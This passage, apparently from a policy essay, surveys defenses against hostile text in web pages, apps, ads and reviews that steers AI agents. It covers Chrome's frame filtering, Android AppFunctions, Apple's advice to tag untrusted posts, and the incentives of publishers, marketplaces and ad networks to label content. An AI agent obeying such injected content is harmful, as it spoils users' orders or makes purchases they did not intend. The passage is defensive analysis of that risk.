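Chrome has one protection closer to masking. Nikolić and colleagues report that the model behind Chrome's agent doesn't receive embedded frames from sites unrelated to the user's task. This should hide many web ads, which often come in such frames.

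Android apps can offer agents defined functions through AppFunctions, which McCullough (2026) announced for Google in February. These functions return data in named fields, so an app could keep a review separate from its own text. But Google's *Overview of AppFunctions* describes no standard field for identifying content from outsiders. AppFunctions is still experimental, and in May only selected testers could use it with Gemini.

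Gemini can also operate apps through their screens, which requires no work from developers (InfoQ, 2026), so nobody has to supply labels. *(A)I Sees What You Don't* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents developed independently of the phone's maker lack a dedicated interface for exchanging data with Android. These agents treat the screenshot as an accurate picture of the phone's state.

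Apple's *Secure your app* (2026) gives developers advice similar to Google's. Its example is an invented social network for tea drinkers, whose agent reads friends' posts and calendar invitations. Apple tells developers to treat both as untrusted and shows how to put special tags around posts before the model reads them. It describes tagging as a probabilistic defense and recommends fixed checks, such as asking the user before a purchase, as the baseline.

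No ad network appears to label its ads for agents yet. Some ads have class names in the accessibility tree that identify them as ads, but these names are only a by-product of how developers build apps.

### Who has a reason to label

Websites that know which of their content is untrusted don't always benefit from labeling it accurately. In W3C's *Agentic Browsing and the Web's Security Model* (2025), the minutes of a discussion at the web's main standards body, one participant said that "incentives don't align" because a publisher who didn't want automated visitors would mark all its content untrusted and all its ads trusted. Another pointed out that a shop could label its real price unsafe and steer agents toward a higher price labeled safe.

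A partial remedy is to allow labels to reduce trust but not increase it, as Prismata does. An ad network then couldn't declare its ads safe, although a publisher could still hide useful content from agents.

Marketplaces have more reason to label reviews and listings, because customers may stop using agents there if hostile text ruins their orders. But many also sell sponsored placements, which lose value if agents can't see them. Developers who refused Doubao access to their apps have little reason to label anything for it.

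Ad networks could lose the most, since advertisers may not want to pay for ads that agents never see. Some ads are also useful to the user. A participant in the W3C discussion gave the example of a discounted flight that an agent planning a trip might reasonably consider. But advertisers also don't want to pay for an agent's mistaken taps, and labels could help networks avoid charging for them.

Google has interests on both sides, because it makes Android and Gemini and also runs AdMob. It is also in the best position to act. It could add labels to AdMob's SDK without waiting for app developers, and require developers to label user content before it adds their apps to Gemini's permitted list. AppLovin, the other large ad network for Android games, would be the next most important company to persuade.
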